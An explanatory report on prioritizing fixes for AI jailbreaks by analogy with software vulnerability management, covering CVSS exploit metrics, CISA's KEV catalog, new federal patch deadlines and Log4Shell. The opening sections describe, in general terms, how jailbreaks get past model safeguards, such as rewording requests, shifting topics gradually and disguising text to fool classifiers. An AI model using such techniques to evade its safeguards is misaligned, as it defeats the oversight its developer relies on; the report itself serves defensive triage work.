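# Using evidence of real-world exploitation to prioritize fixes for AI jailbreaks

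## What are jailbreaks, and why compare them with software vulnerabilities?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, so that the model produces something its developer meant it to refuse. Researchers and users report jailbreaks to the companies that run the models, and those companies have to decide which reports to deal with first. Software security teams have long faced the same kind of decision, and the vocabulary for it comes from their field. They now rank flaws partly by evidence about whether a means of attack is circulating, whether anyone has seen an attack, and how likely an attack is in the coming weeks.

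### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break its security, for instance to read private data or take control of a machine. Most publicly reported vulnerabilities receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public catalog number such as CVE-2021-44228. The vendor of the affected product or an outside security research group typically assigns the identifier, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset of CVE records. An identifier lets everyone refer to the same flaw, but it doesn't mean the flaw is dangerous. In 2024 the Linux project began assigning identifiers to thousands of bug fixes, which raised the CVE totals for that year and the next.

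An exploit is code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. A proof of concept is a published demonstration that someone can exploit the vulnerability, though it may need much more work before it is reliable against real targets. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. The vendor writes the patch, but usually every organization that runs the software has to install it, and installing it can interrupt what the software is doing.

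### Jailbreaks and the safeguards they get past

An AI provider is the company that runs a model and its safeguards. The provider trains the model to decline dangerous requests and adds other safeguards around it, such as classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check prompts and outputs and block those they classify as harmful. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic sets the classifiers on one of its Claude models to block many requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin. A jailbreak may therefore get past the classifiers and still reach only material within that margin.

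Jailbreaks differ widely in what they give an attacker. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which stay within or close to the safety margin; narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unblock a specific harmful behavior; and universal jailbreaks, which unblock a whole range of harmful behaviors. It expected many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones for Fable 5, and at the end of June 2026 it knew of no universal ones. Some people jailbreak a model by rewording a request, some by gradually shifting the subject over a long conversation, and some by disguising the text so that the classifier misclassifies it. A technique family is a group of differently worded jailbreaks that work for the same reason, and a finding is one reported jailbreak waiting for the provider to assess and fix it.

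The security newsletter Resilient Cyber advises practitioners to think of a jailbreak as the AI equivalent of exploiting a vulnerability (*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, 2026). This is more accurate than equating a jailbreak with the vulnerability itself, because a jailbreak is a procedure, like an exploit. The underlying weakness is in what the model learned or in the classifier's decision boundary, and it can be hard to locate.

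Fixing a jailbreak also differs from fixing a software vulnerability. When outside researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocked more innocent coding and debugging requests than the old one had. A fix can therefore miss a few attempts and block legitimate requests, which is one reason for a provider not to treat every finding as an emergency. Another reason is that people will keep finding jailbreaks. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, and Resilient Cyber cites a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible adversarial prompt.

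### Severity, likelihood and three signals

Severity is how much harm a software flaw or a jailbreak would cause if someone used it, and likelihood is how probable it is that someone will. Suppose a hospital has one flaw in its patient records system and another in its appointments page. An attacker could use the first to delete every file, but building the attack would take a skilled team months, and nobody appears to have tried. The second exposes only the names of tomorrow's visitors, but anyone can download a working exploit, and the hospital's logs show attempts every night. The records flaw is more severe, but the appointments flaw is more likely to cause trouble this week, so a team with limited time needs to consider both severity and likelihood when deciding which to fix first.

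A jailbreak's severity is likewise separate from how likely it is to cause harm. A universal jailbreak is severe, but it is unlikely to hurt anyone as long as only the researcher who reported it in confidence knows about it. A minor jailbreak that thousands of people are sharing on a forum is more likely to cause harm, even though it is less severe.

Three signals help estimate how likely attackers are to use an exploit or jailbreak. Public availability means that someone has published it or that attackers can easily obtain it. Observed use, which security people call exploitation "in the wild", means there is evidence that attackers have used it. Predicted use is an estimated probability that attackers will use it within a set period. In software, Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores, which rate vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, can reflect available exploit code and reported attacks.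 The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists vulnerabilities with observed use in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. For predicted use, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days.

These signals don't always appear together. An exploit may be public for years without anyone using it in an attack, and attackers may use an exploit that nobody has published. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploitation, found that about a third of the 2025 vulnerabilities linked to ransomware still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so a team that waited for public exploit code would have missed them.

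Exploitation of a vulnerability can also fade or stop. *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024), a study by the Cyentia Institute, the research firm that develops the EPSS model, covers almost 14,000 vulnerabilities with some record of exploitation. Only about 10,000 of them showed any activity during 2023. Attackers targeted some every day of the year, and others for a short period and then hardly at all. In his introduction, Jay Jacobs, who created EPSS, calls "exploited in the wild" "a relatively meaningless label" because it doesn't show how recent, heavy or widespread the attacks are.

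### Log4Shell

This report uses one vulnerability, Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228), as an example throughout. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that thousands of software packages use to record what a system is doing. An attacker who could get a specially written message logged could make the system fetch and run code the attacker chose. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the official US inquiry, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw privately on November 24, 2021. It became public on December 9, and a patch and the CVE identifier followed on December 10. One company saw a spike in scanning for vulnerable systems less than two hours after disclosure, and five days after disclosure the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 exploitation attempts per second. The only pre-disclosure activity the Board could confirm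 began on December 1 and looked like someone testing the engineer's own demonstration code. Log4Shell received the highest possible CVSS score, 10.0, yet by July 2022 the Board judged that attackers had exploited it less than many experts had predicted from its severity.

Attacks this quick are no longer exceptional. According to data from the security company Rapid7, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a longer delay, with a median of 80 days between publication of a CVE and the first evidence of exploitation. Its data include old vulnerabilities that attackers first exploited months or years after publication, which raises the median. But 23% of the vulnerabilities showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication, which left defenders no time to respond.

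### More flaws than anyone can fix

Everyone could see that Log4Shell should be fixed first. Even so, one US federal department told the Board that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, which delayed its response to other vulnerabilities. In most weeks, defenders face a long list of vulnerabilities and no obvious one to fix first. Epoch AI counts 17,223 CVE records published in November 2026, up from 3,009 in November 2025. That earlier month was unusually low, but no month before June 2026 had reached 7,000. Much of the growth comes from AI models that search code for flaws.

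NIST (2026), which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, used to aim to analyze every CVE and add details such as a severity score. It analyzed nearly 42,000 in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Since April 15, 2026, it has prioritized CVEs that meet certain criteria and has not scheduled the rest for analysis. Tenable (2026), a security company that contributed data to Verizon's annual breach report, finds that organizations are also taking longer to install patches, even for vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

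The list is manageable because attackers ignore most of it. Garrity counted 495 vulnerabilities whose exploitation first became known in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in those six months. VulnCheck gathered reports from security companies, researchers and government agencies, 79 of which were the first to report at least one case. It also monitored vulnerable machines of its own, where it saw attacks on 61 of the 495. Some of the exploited flaws dated from earlier years, so the 1.4% compares the number of newly exploited flaws with the number of newly published ones. It is not the share of a given set of vulnerabilities that attackers eventually use.

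The share of CVEs ever exploited is higher. Of the 237,687 CVEs published up to May 31, 2024, the Cyentia Institute found 13,807 with any exploitation on record, or about 6%. *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, 2026) still gave a range of 5 to 7% this April. Both ways of counting miss attacks that nobody notices or reports, and the Board found that many organizations did not even collect information on Log4Shell exploitation. Both may also include some harmless activity, since scanning by researchers was hard to tell apart from scanning by criminals.

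The 1.4% is probably already out of date. October and November 2026 together brought almost as many new CVEs as the whole first half of the year, and sources differ on whether attacks are keeping up. Cisco's threat researchers reported that published vulnerabilities rose 105% in a year while additions to the KEV catalog rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 vulnerabilities, of which attackers had exploited one. But Google saw exploitation grow by almost 100% (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). Even if attacks doubled, the exploited share would stay in the low single digits of a percent, and a team that picked flaws to patch at random would spend nearly all its time on ones that nobody was attacking.

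### The gap on the AI side

AI providers are starting to face the same problem, with much less to help them prioritize. In June 2026 Anthropic opened a program for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 and announced a team to monitor the main submission channels around the clock. In the same post, Anthropic wrote that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which findings are most urgent, and that governments had none for deciding when to act. A footnote gives CVSS as an example of the standards that other areas of security already have. Anthropic has since published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks, which uses the software vulnerability Log4Shell in a worked example.

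In another footnote in the June post, Anthropic notes that no software is free of vulnerabilities, just as no model is free of jailbreaks, but that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch. This difference weakens the comparison. Evidence that a vulnerability is urgent is useful to a software team largely because a patch is available.

Resilient Cyber argues that people in software security took twenty years to learn that severity scores help only when combined with evidence of exploitation and knowledge of what a system is used for, and that AI providers could repeat the early mistakes by starting from severity alone. The argument is plausible for software, where several organizations collect that evidence and anyone can look up a CVE identifier to see what they have found. For jailbreaks, it assumes that someone can gather the evidence. Can providers learn which jailbreaks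 are publicly available, which ones attackers are using, and which they are likely to use next? Would knowing this help providers fix the right findings first?

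## How does exploit evidence change a CVSS score?

Evidence about exploits affects a CVSS score through one optional metric, which can only lower the score. By default, CVSS scores a vulnerability as if attackers already have a working exploit, and the metric lowers that score when someone records that they probably don't.

### Base metrics and threat metrics

FIRST, a US nonprofit that supports the teams who respond to computer security incidents, owns CVSS and published the current specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, in 2023. An analyst scores a flaw by picking a value for each of a set of metrics. The base metrics describe properties of the flaw that stay the same over time and for every user. They include whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, and how badly a successful attack would damage the secrecy,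 accuracy or availability of the system's data and services.

Threat metrics, called temporal metrics in version 3.1, describe things that change after a flaw becomes known, such as the appearance of exploit code or the first attacks. Environmental metrics let an organization adjust the score for its own network, for instance because a firewall shields the vulnerable machine. A vector lists the chosen values as abbreviations, and a calculator converts it into a score. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 or more are Critical.

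### Version 3.1: a multiplier close to 1

Log4Shell's score of 10.0 dates from 2021, before version 4.0 existed. In version 3.1, FIRST calls the exploit metric Exploit Code Maturity and attaches a multiplier to each value:

| Value | Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| High | Reliable automated tools are widely available, or an attack needs no code and the details are widely known | 1 |
| Functional | Exploit code works in most situations | 0.97 |
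| Proof-of-Concept | Code exists but may need substantial changes by a skilled attacker | 0.94 |
| Unproven | No exploit code is available, or the exploit is theoretical | 0.91 |
| Not Defined | There is too little information to choose | 1 |

The formula also contains two other temporal metrics. Remediation Level runs from 1 when there is no fix down to 0.95 when the vendor has issued an official one, and Report Confidence runs from 1 for a confirmed flaw down to 0.92 for a doubtful report. The temporal score is

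base score × Exploit Code Maturity × Remediation Level × Report Confidence,

rounded up to the next tenth.

While Log4Shell was still a private report, an outside analyst who knew of no exploit code would have chosen Unproven, and the score would have been 10.0 × 0.91 = 9.1. Once the flaw was public and automated attacks had begun, the right value was High, which gives 10.0. The official patch then lowered the score to 9.5, even though the attacks continued. The change from no available exploit to mass attack raised the score by 0.9 points, and the flaw stayed Critical throughout.

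The patch lowers the score because FIRST holds that urgency decreases as a fix becomes final. That makes some sense for a vendor, but for a team that hasn't installed the patch yet, its release is a reason to act. CVSS version 4.0 no longer includes Remediation Level or Report Confidence.

Since no multiplier is greater than 1, evidence of attacks can't raise a flaw's score above its base score. A flaw with a base score of 9.0 stays at 9.0 however many people are exploiting it, so it still ranks below one with a base score of 10.0 that nobody knows how to exploit.

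### Version 4.0: what counts as "Attacked"

Version 4.0 renames the metric Exploit Maturity and reduces it to three values plus a default. FIRST sets these conditions, all judged on the information the analyst has:

- **Attacked** applies if someone has reported attacks on the flaw, whether or not they succeeded, or if tools that simplify attacks, such as exploit toolkits, are available publicly or privately. Either condition is enough.
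- **Proof-of-Concept** applies if proof-of-concept code is public and the analyst knows of no reported attempts and no public tools that simplify them.
- **Unreported** applies if the analyst knows of no public proof of concept, no reported attempts and no public tools that simplify them.

Reported attacks mattered much less in the older definitions. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity*, a page from a US center that coordinates vulnerability reports, sets out the definitions from successive versions. Up to version 3.1, they depended mainly on what code was available, and the clearest mention of actual attacks was of a worm or virus delivering the exploit. An analyst who read version 3.1 literally could therefore have marked a flaw Unproven during a ransomware campaign if the attackers used private code, as they did for some of the ransomware-linked flaws that VulnCheck counted. In version 4.0, one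 reported attempt is enough to rate a flaw Attacked.

But Attacked also merges two of the signals that the first section kept apart. A flaw gets this value if criminals are using it, which is observed use, or if a convenient tool for exploiting it exists, which is closer to public availability. Someone who receives only the value can't tell which the analyst found. A team that wants to treat attacks under way as an emergency and a new tool as a warning has to go back to the original evidence.

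The default value, Not Defined, means that the analyst has no reliable information about exploits. The calculator treats it as Attacked because FIRST holds that a score should assume the worst case until better information is available. A team therefore doesn't get a lower score just because it hasn't looked for exploits, but most scores start out too high. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, published in January 2026, acknowledges that the default assumes a working exploit even though only 3 to 5% of CVEs have known ones.

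### How the metric enters a version 4.0 score

Version 4.0 uses scored groups of vectors instead of a multiplier. FIRST sorted the 15 million or so possible vectors into 270 groups of roughly similar severity. Experts compared vectors representing the groups, and FIRST used their answers to rank the groups by severity and give each one a score. Interpolation can slightly lower the score of a vector that is milder than the worst in its group.

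A six-digit code identifies each group. Each digit summarizes one aspect of the flaw, and 0 is the most severe level. The fifth digit, Exploit Maturity, is 0 for Attacked, 1 for Proof-of-Concept and 2 for Unreported. For example, a flaw might let anyone gain full control of the vulnerable system, but not of other systems, over the network without an account or any action by a user. Its code is 000200 if attackers are exploiting it, 000210 if there is only a proof of concept, and 000220 if there is neither. The score table, copied in Debian's *constants4.py*, gives 9.3, 8.9 and 8.1 for these codes, and no interpolation applies.

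The table below adds a more severe flaw and a milder one, both equally easy to reach. It also shows the version 3.1 scores for all three flaws when the other temporal metrics are neutral.

| Effect of a successful attack | 3.1 High | 3.1 Proof-of-Concept | 3.1 Unproven | 4.0 Attacked | 4.0 Proof-of-Concept | 4.0 Unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of the system, severe damage to others | 10.0 | 9.4 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 9.1 |
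| Full control of the system only | 9.8 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| Limited damage to the system only | 7.3 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 2.7 |

The new method changes almost nothing for the worst flaws, and the score of a flaw like Log4Shell still moves by 0.9 points. But in the bottom row, a lack of exploit evidence now lowers the score by 4.2 points instead of 0.6.

This can change the order in which a team fixes flaws. Suppose one flaw does limited damage and is under attack, while another gives full control, but only to someone with an ordinary user account, and has no known exploit. Version 3.1 scores the attacked flaw 7.3 and the other 8.1, while version 4.0 scores them 6.9 and 6.3. The hospital in the first section faced this choice, and version 4.0 can correctly rank the attacked flaw first, which version 3.1 could not. This requires someone to have recorded that the second flaw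 has no known exploit. If that metric is left blank, the second flaw scores 8.7 and ranks first again.

### Who fills in the metric

Under version 3.1, vendors and security analysts were generally supposed to set both the base and temporal metrics, although FIRST acknowledged that they typically published only the base metrics. Under version 4.0, that job belongs to the consumer, the organization that runs the vulnerable software. FIRST advises consumers to use several sources of threat intelligence, prefer sources that cover all vulnerabilities, update the value as often as possible and automate the process.

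The scores that most people look up therefore leave the metric blank. NVD, the US National Vulnerability Database, scores only the base metrics, though it offers a calculator for users who want to add temporal or threat values. It is hard to know how many do, because organizations have little reason to publish their adjusted scores.

Base scores and adjusted scores also look alike. A 9.3 can mean either that attackers are exploiting the flaw or that nobody has checked. FIRST tries to deal with this through labels, which help only if people print them next to the score: CVSS-B for base metrics alone, CVSS-BT for base metrics and threat information, and CVSS-BTE for a score that also includes the environment.

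Two careful organizations can also arrive at different adjusted scores for the same flaw. FIRST's guide gives the example of a flaw in PowerShell, a Windows administration tool, for which some intelligence sources list a proof of concept and others may not. The guide lets each organization choose its sources, which is realistic but makes the adjusted score depend partly on which sources an organization subscribes to.

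### Does a high score predict attacks?

Many organizations patch by base score alone, so it matters how well base scores predict exploitation. *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) is the best-known test of this, and it uses a method that researchers used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. Those researchers compared lung cancer patients with similar people who didn't have the disease and checked how many in each group smoked. Allodi and Massacci compared vulnerabilities that had recorded attacks with similar ones that didn't, and checked how many in each group had a high CVSS score, a published proof of concept or an exploit for sale on the black market.

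One study found that fixing a vulnerability because its CVSS score is high works no better than picking vulnerabilities at random. A public proof of concept was a significantly better guide to what to fix, and a black-market exploit was the best of the three.

An earlier version of the study, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013), gives the underlying counts. The authors took 49,599 vulnerabilities from NVD and checked which of them appeared in three other collections:

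- 1,277 vulnerabilities that the security company Symantec had seen in attacks
- 8,122 with a proof of concept in Exploit-DB, a public archive
- 114 that criminals had built into exploit kits, which are packages sold on the black market that attack a visitor's computer automatically

We can use these counts to calculate how well four simple patching rules would have done. Coverage is the share of all exploited flaws that a rule selects, and efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit.

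| Fix every flaw that... | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| scores 9 or more | 48% | 9% |
| scores 6 or more | 79% | 4% |
| has a proof of concept in Exploit-DB | 31% | 5% |
| is in a black-market exploit kit | under 9% | 76% |

Picking vulnerabilities at random would have had an efficiency of just under 3%. Picking those with a CVSS score of 9 or more does better, and in these raw counts it also does better than picking those with a proof of concept. The 2014 conclusion differs because it rests on comparisons between similar vulnerabilities. Many entries in NVD and Exploit-DB may concern old or rare software whose exploitation Symantec would never have noticed, and the raw counts include all of them as unexploited. A security team chooses among flaws in software it runs, so comparisons between similar vulnerabilities are closer to its problem.

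The matching may be too strict, however. The 2013 version also matched vulnerabilities on some of the technical properties that go into the CVSS score. If attackers prefer flaws that give them full control, and the study compares such flaws only with one another, the result leaves out part of what the score gets right. "No better than random" therefore probably understates how well CVSS works, although an efficiency of 9% is still poor.

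The black-market result also has a weakness, because exploit kits attack large numbers of ordinary computers, and an antivirus company is best placed to see those attacks. Symantec's data recorded whether it had seen an attack but not how many, and left out attacks aimed at a particular company. The result still gives some support to version 4.0's decision to count privately sold toolkits as Attacked. It doesn't support counting every tool that makes an attack easier, because Symantec had seen attacks on only 4% of the flaws that had a proof of concept in Exploit-DB but were not in an exploit kit.

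*Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (2018) repeats the criticism, citing the 2014 study and two others for the finding that CVSS scores don't correlate well with attacks. It also notes that the security standard for companies handling payment cards required them to patch every vulnerability scoring 4 or more.

### The reply: severity is not risk

Defenders of CVSS say the base score was never meant to predict attacks. In a doctoral thesis, Allodi agrees, describing the score as a technical measure of severity and criticizing organizations that use it as a measure of risk, as if every flaw were equally likely to attract attackers. NIST (2022) compared the base equation with the judgment of the experts who maintain CVSS and found an average difference of 0.13 points. This shows that the equation closely reproduces expert opinion, but not that the experts are right about the harm.

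The reply is a fair defense of the people who designed the score, but it doesn't justify patching by it. The 2013 study quotes a US government protocol that told organizations to use base scores to help decide what to fix first. The reply also doesn't apply to the Exploit Maturity metric, which FIRST defines as a measure of how likely an attack is. Once a team fills in that metric, the score mixes severity with likelihood, and a middling score could reflect either a dangerous flaw that nobody is exploiting or a modest one under attack.

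FIRST now advises against relying on base scores alone. In its guide, it recommends that teams wanting to fill in the exploit metric start with CISA's KEV catalog, which is free and public.

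## How does a list of exploited vulnerabilities set patch deadlines?

When CISA adds a vulnerability to the KEV catalog, its list of flaws that attackers have used, US federal civilian agencies have to fix it by a deadline. Under the original rules, the deadline for a recent vulnerability was normally two weeks. Under rules CISA issued in June 2026, deadlines also depend on where the vulnerable machine is and what an attacker could do to it, and vulnerabilities outside the catalog have deadlines too.

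### The 2021 directive

CISA started the catalog in November 2021 through *BOD 22-01*, a binding operational directive that federal civilian agencies must follow. The directive gave agencies two weeks to fix a listed vulnerability if its CVE identifier dated from 2021 or later, and six months if it was older. CISA could change these defaults when the risk was grave, and Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* mentions deadlines as short as one week. The directive doesn't bind anyone outside the federal government, but CISA recommends the catalog to all organizations.

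CISA wanted agencies to patch exploited flaws before those that merely had high CVSS scores. It estimated that attackers had used less than 4% of all known vulnerabilities, and noted that many critical ones are so complex that nobody has seen an attack on them outside a laboratory. Attackers also exploit flaws with lower scores. They may use one to get into a network and then others to gain more control, a practice called chaining. A team that patched only critical flaws could leave all the flaws used in such an attack unpatched.

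### What counts as exploitation

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* lists three criteria for adding a vulnerability to the catalog: a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear remedy. The identifier specifies which flaw agencies must fix, and a similar catalog for jailbreaks would need an equivalent. The remedy is usually an update from the vendor, but it can be taking the product off the network if it is too old to get updates. The catalog can therefore omit a flaw that attackers are using but nobody knows how to fix.

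Active exploitation means that someone has run, or tried to run, malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. An attempt counts even if it fails, for example because the target isn't vulnerable. Attacks on a honeypot, a decoy machine set up to attract and record attackers, also count. Scanning for vulnerable machines doesn't. After Log4Shell was disclosed, one failed attempt to run malicious code would have been enough for an entry on the list, but the early spike in scanning would not have been enough by itself.

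A proof of concept isn't enough to put a flaw in the catalog either. Researchers and vendors routinely exchange such code while they work on a patch. CISA accepts that publishing it can make attacks more likely, but publication doesn't show that anyone has attacked or will. The Exploit-DB counts in the previous section support CISA's choice not to treat a proof of concept as evidence of exploitation. A flaw can also enter the catalog without a public proof of concept. CISA's test is stricter than the one in CVSS version 4.0, which also counts the availability of a tool that makes attacks easier.

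### Why the bar is high

Most of CISA's evidence comes from security vendors, researchers and other governments. When one of them reports an attack, CISA's staff meet with them to discuss the evidence. The staff treat the affected vendor's advisories as accurate, but check press coverage and academic papers against the original sources. If they don't consider such a report "100% accurate", they make an internal note and leave the flaw off the list until they have better evidence.

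The requirements for listing a flaw are strict, but each entry in the catalog is an order to more than a hundred agencies. CISA grants no waivers, and under BOD 22-01 an agency that couldn't fix a listed flaw in time had to remove or isolate the affected machine. A mistaken entry would cause a lot of pointless work, and a few might lead agencies to take other entries less seriously. When people ask why a flaw they have seen in attacks is missing, CISA reminds them that the catalog is part of a mandatory program and that a flaw needs an identifier and a remedy as well as evidence of exploitation.

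Entries in the catalog are nearly permanent. CISA removes one only if the vendor's update causes more problems than the flaw, and restores it once the vendor has fixed the update. CISA also warns that a new entry doesn't mean attacks are happening now. Jay Jacobs objected that the phrase "exploited in the wild" covers both a single attack years ago and a current mass campaign, and the same objection applies to the catalog.

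The catalog had 1,814 entries on December 6, 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*, which uses CISA's data. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions from January 1 to November 27, compared with 224 in the same period of 2025. Most of the increase came after July. About 71% of the new entries have CVE identifiers from 2026, though the oldest date from 2008. CISA still added only 42 flaws in the first 27 days of November, while Epoch AI counted more than 17,000 new CVE records that month.

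### A decision tree instead of a score

CISA recommends using the catalog together with SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), a decision tree that leads from facts about a flaw to an action. In the version that Nucleus Security's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* describes, an analyst answers four questions:

- **Exploitation:** is there no sign of it, a public proof of concept, or active exploitation?
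- **Automation:** can attackers automate the attack?
- **Technical impact:** does the attacker get partial or total control?
- **Mission and well-being:** would the effect on the organization's work and on people be low, medium or high?

Each combination of answers leads to an action, from Track (monitor the flaw), through Attend, to Act (fix it as soon as possible).

Two flaws can get the same CVSS score for different reasons. A decision tree lets the analyst see which answer led to the action and which new fact would change it. SSVC's exploitation question also separates the public availability of an exploit from its observed use, while CVSS version 4.0 partly merges the two.

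A tree doesn't rank flaws that end at the same action, so a team with 500 flaws marked Attend still has to decide where to begin. Someone also has to choose the action for each combination, which takes as much judgment as choosing the weights in a scoring formula.

### The 2026 directive

On June 10, 2026, CISA replaced its fixed deadlines with a tree of this kind. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives attackers' use of AI as one reason for the change, since it may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. Toulas's *CISA tells govt agencies to patch critical exploited flaws in 3 days* (2026) reports that the new directive revoked BOD 22-01. It also revoked BOD 19-02, a 2019 directive under which agencies used CVSS severity to prioritize flaws in internet-connected systems.

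The deadline now depends on four yes-or-no variables:

- **Public exposure:** can untrusted people reach the vulnerable machine over a public network such as the internet?
- **KEV status:** is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- **Automatable exploitation:** can attackers reliably automate every step, from finding targets to breaking in?
- **Technical impact:** does the attacker gain total control of the software, or all the information on the system, rather than something more limited?

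These give 16 combinations, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists in full. The table below pairs them to show how a KEV listing affects the deadline. Deadlines are in calendar days.

| Publicly exposed? | Automatable? | Control | Deadline if not in the catalog | Deadline if in the catalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and a check for compromise |
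| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and a check for compromise |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and a check for compromise |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 14 days |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine. Some summaries of the table contain mistakes. For example, Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) assigns a three-day deadline to every listed flaw that gives attackers total control, but the deadline is 14 days if the machine isn't exposed and they can't automate the attack.

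In the table, the deadline depends mostly on how many of the conditions hold. An agency has three days if three or four hold, 14 days if two hold, and 60 days if one holds. If none holds, it can wait for the next upgrade. But a KEV listing alone sets a 14-day deadline, and total control alone sets no fixed deadline. CISA therefore gives observed exploitation more weight than severity, whereas patching by CVSS base score puts severity first.

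The table has no column for whether a proof of concept is public, although this is normally a factor in SSVC. A published proof of concept can therefore shorten the deadline only indirectly, for instance by showing that attackers could automate the attack.

### Two flaws in the table

For a flaw like Log4Shell, which attackers could automate and which gave them total control, a listing in the KEV catalog makes the most difference on internal machines. Log4Shell is listed, so an agency that found it on a server today would have three days to fix it and would have to check the server for an earlier break-in, whether or not outsiders could reach that server. Without the listing, a public web server would still have a three-day deadline, but an internal server would have 60 days.

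The hospital's records flaw from the first section isn't in the catalog. Suppose it gives total control, each attack needs skilled manual work, and outsiders can't reach the records system. A federal hospital could wait until the next upgrade to fix it. If the system were open to the internet, the hospital would have 14 days. A KEV listing would shorten the deadline to 14 days for the internal system and three days for the exposed one. Only the exposed system would also need a check for compromise.

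The flaw in the hospital's appointments page is less severe than the internal records flaw but would be more urgent. It is exposed and easy to exploit automatically but gives only partial control, so the deadline is 14 days, or three if CISA has listed it. Although the hospital's logs show attacks every night, the table shortens the deadline only once CISA adds the flaw to its catalog. But the deadlines are maximums, and a sensible hospital would act on its logs at once.

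Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that an agency can also extend a deadline by taking the machine off the internet. The article also summarizes CISA's guidance on checking for compromise, which agencies need to do because a patch doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. Within two hours of a listing, staff should work out whether the check applies. Next, they should save evidence that would disappear when the machine is switched off, and only then install the patch. Between 24 and 48 hours after the listing, they look for signs such as unauthorized access and stolen data, and by 72 hours they write a report.

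### Can agencies meet the deadlines?

Agencies must meet the new deadlines starting December 7, 2026. When CISA tried the rules on data from one large agency, 1% of vulnerabilities had a three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. If other agencies are similar, they could save far more work on minor flaws than the urgent ones would add. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's KEV section, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. He wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them today. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

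Missing data is another difficulty. Agencies have to find out for themselves which machines are exposed. CISA publishes the other three answers, but Garrity wrote in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, on the day of the directive, that CISA's data covered only 45.8% of CVEs. For the rest, agencies would have to judge automation and technical impact themselves or get the answers elsewhere. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells such data.

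FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for government use, requires providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't. This cautious default resembles the worst-case assumption in CVSS, and it will make some deadlines shorter than they need to be.

### Does a listing speed up patching?

Organizations fix listed vulnerabilities faster than unlisted ones. The main evidence comes from *A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), a study by Bitsight, a company that scans organizations' internet-facing systems. Half of the listed vulnerabilities were gone from those systems after 175 days, compared with 621 days for unlisted vulnerabilities.

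That makes listed flaws about 3.5 times faster to fix, but part of the difference probably comes from severity. Bitsight's *Slicing through CISA's KEV Catalog* found a smaller gap between listed and unlisted flaws of similar severity. Organizations fixed critical flaws 2.5 times faster if they were in the catalog, and high-severity flaws 1.7 times faster. For medium-severity flaws, Dark Reading quotes the study as finding "almost no difference".

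The comparison doesn't show that the catalog caused these results, although The Record, a security news site, reported them as a positive effect of it. CISA lists a flaw because attackers have used it, and the attacks may also lead to news coverage, vendor warnings and worried customers, any of which could speed up patching without the catalog. Listed flaws also tend to be in more widely used products, which may have better update systems. The result for medium-severity flaws could mean that a listing has little effect by itself, or that many organizations check the catalog only after filtering by severity.

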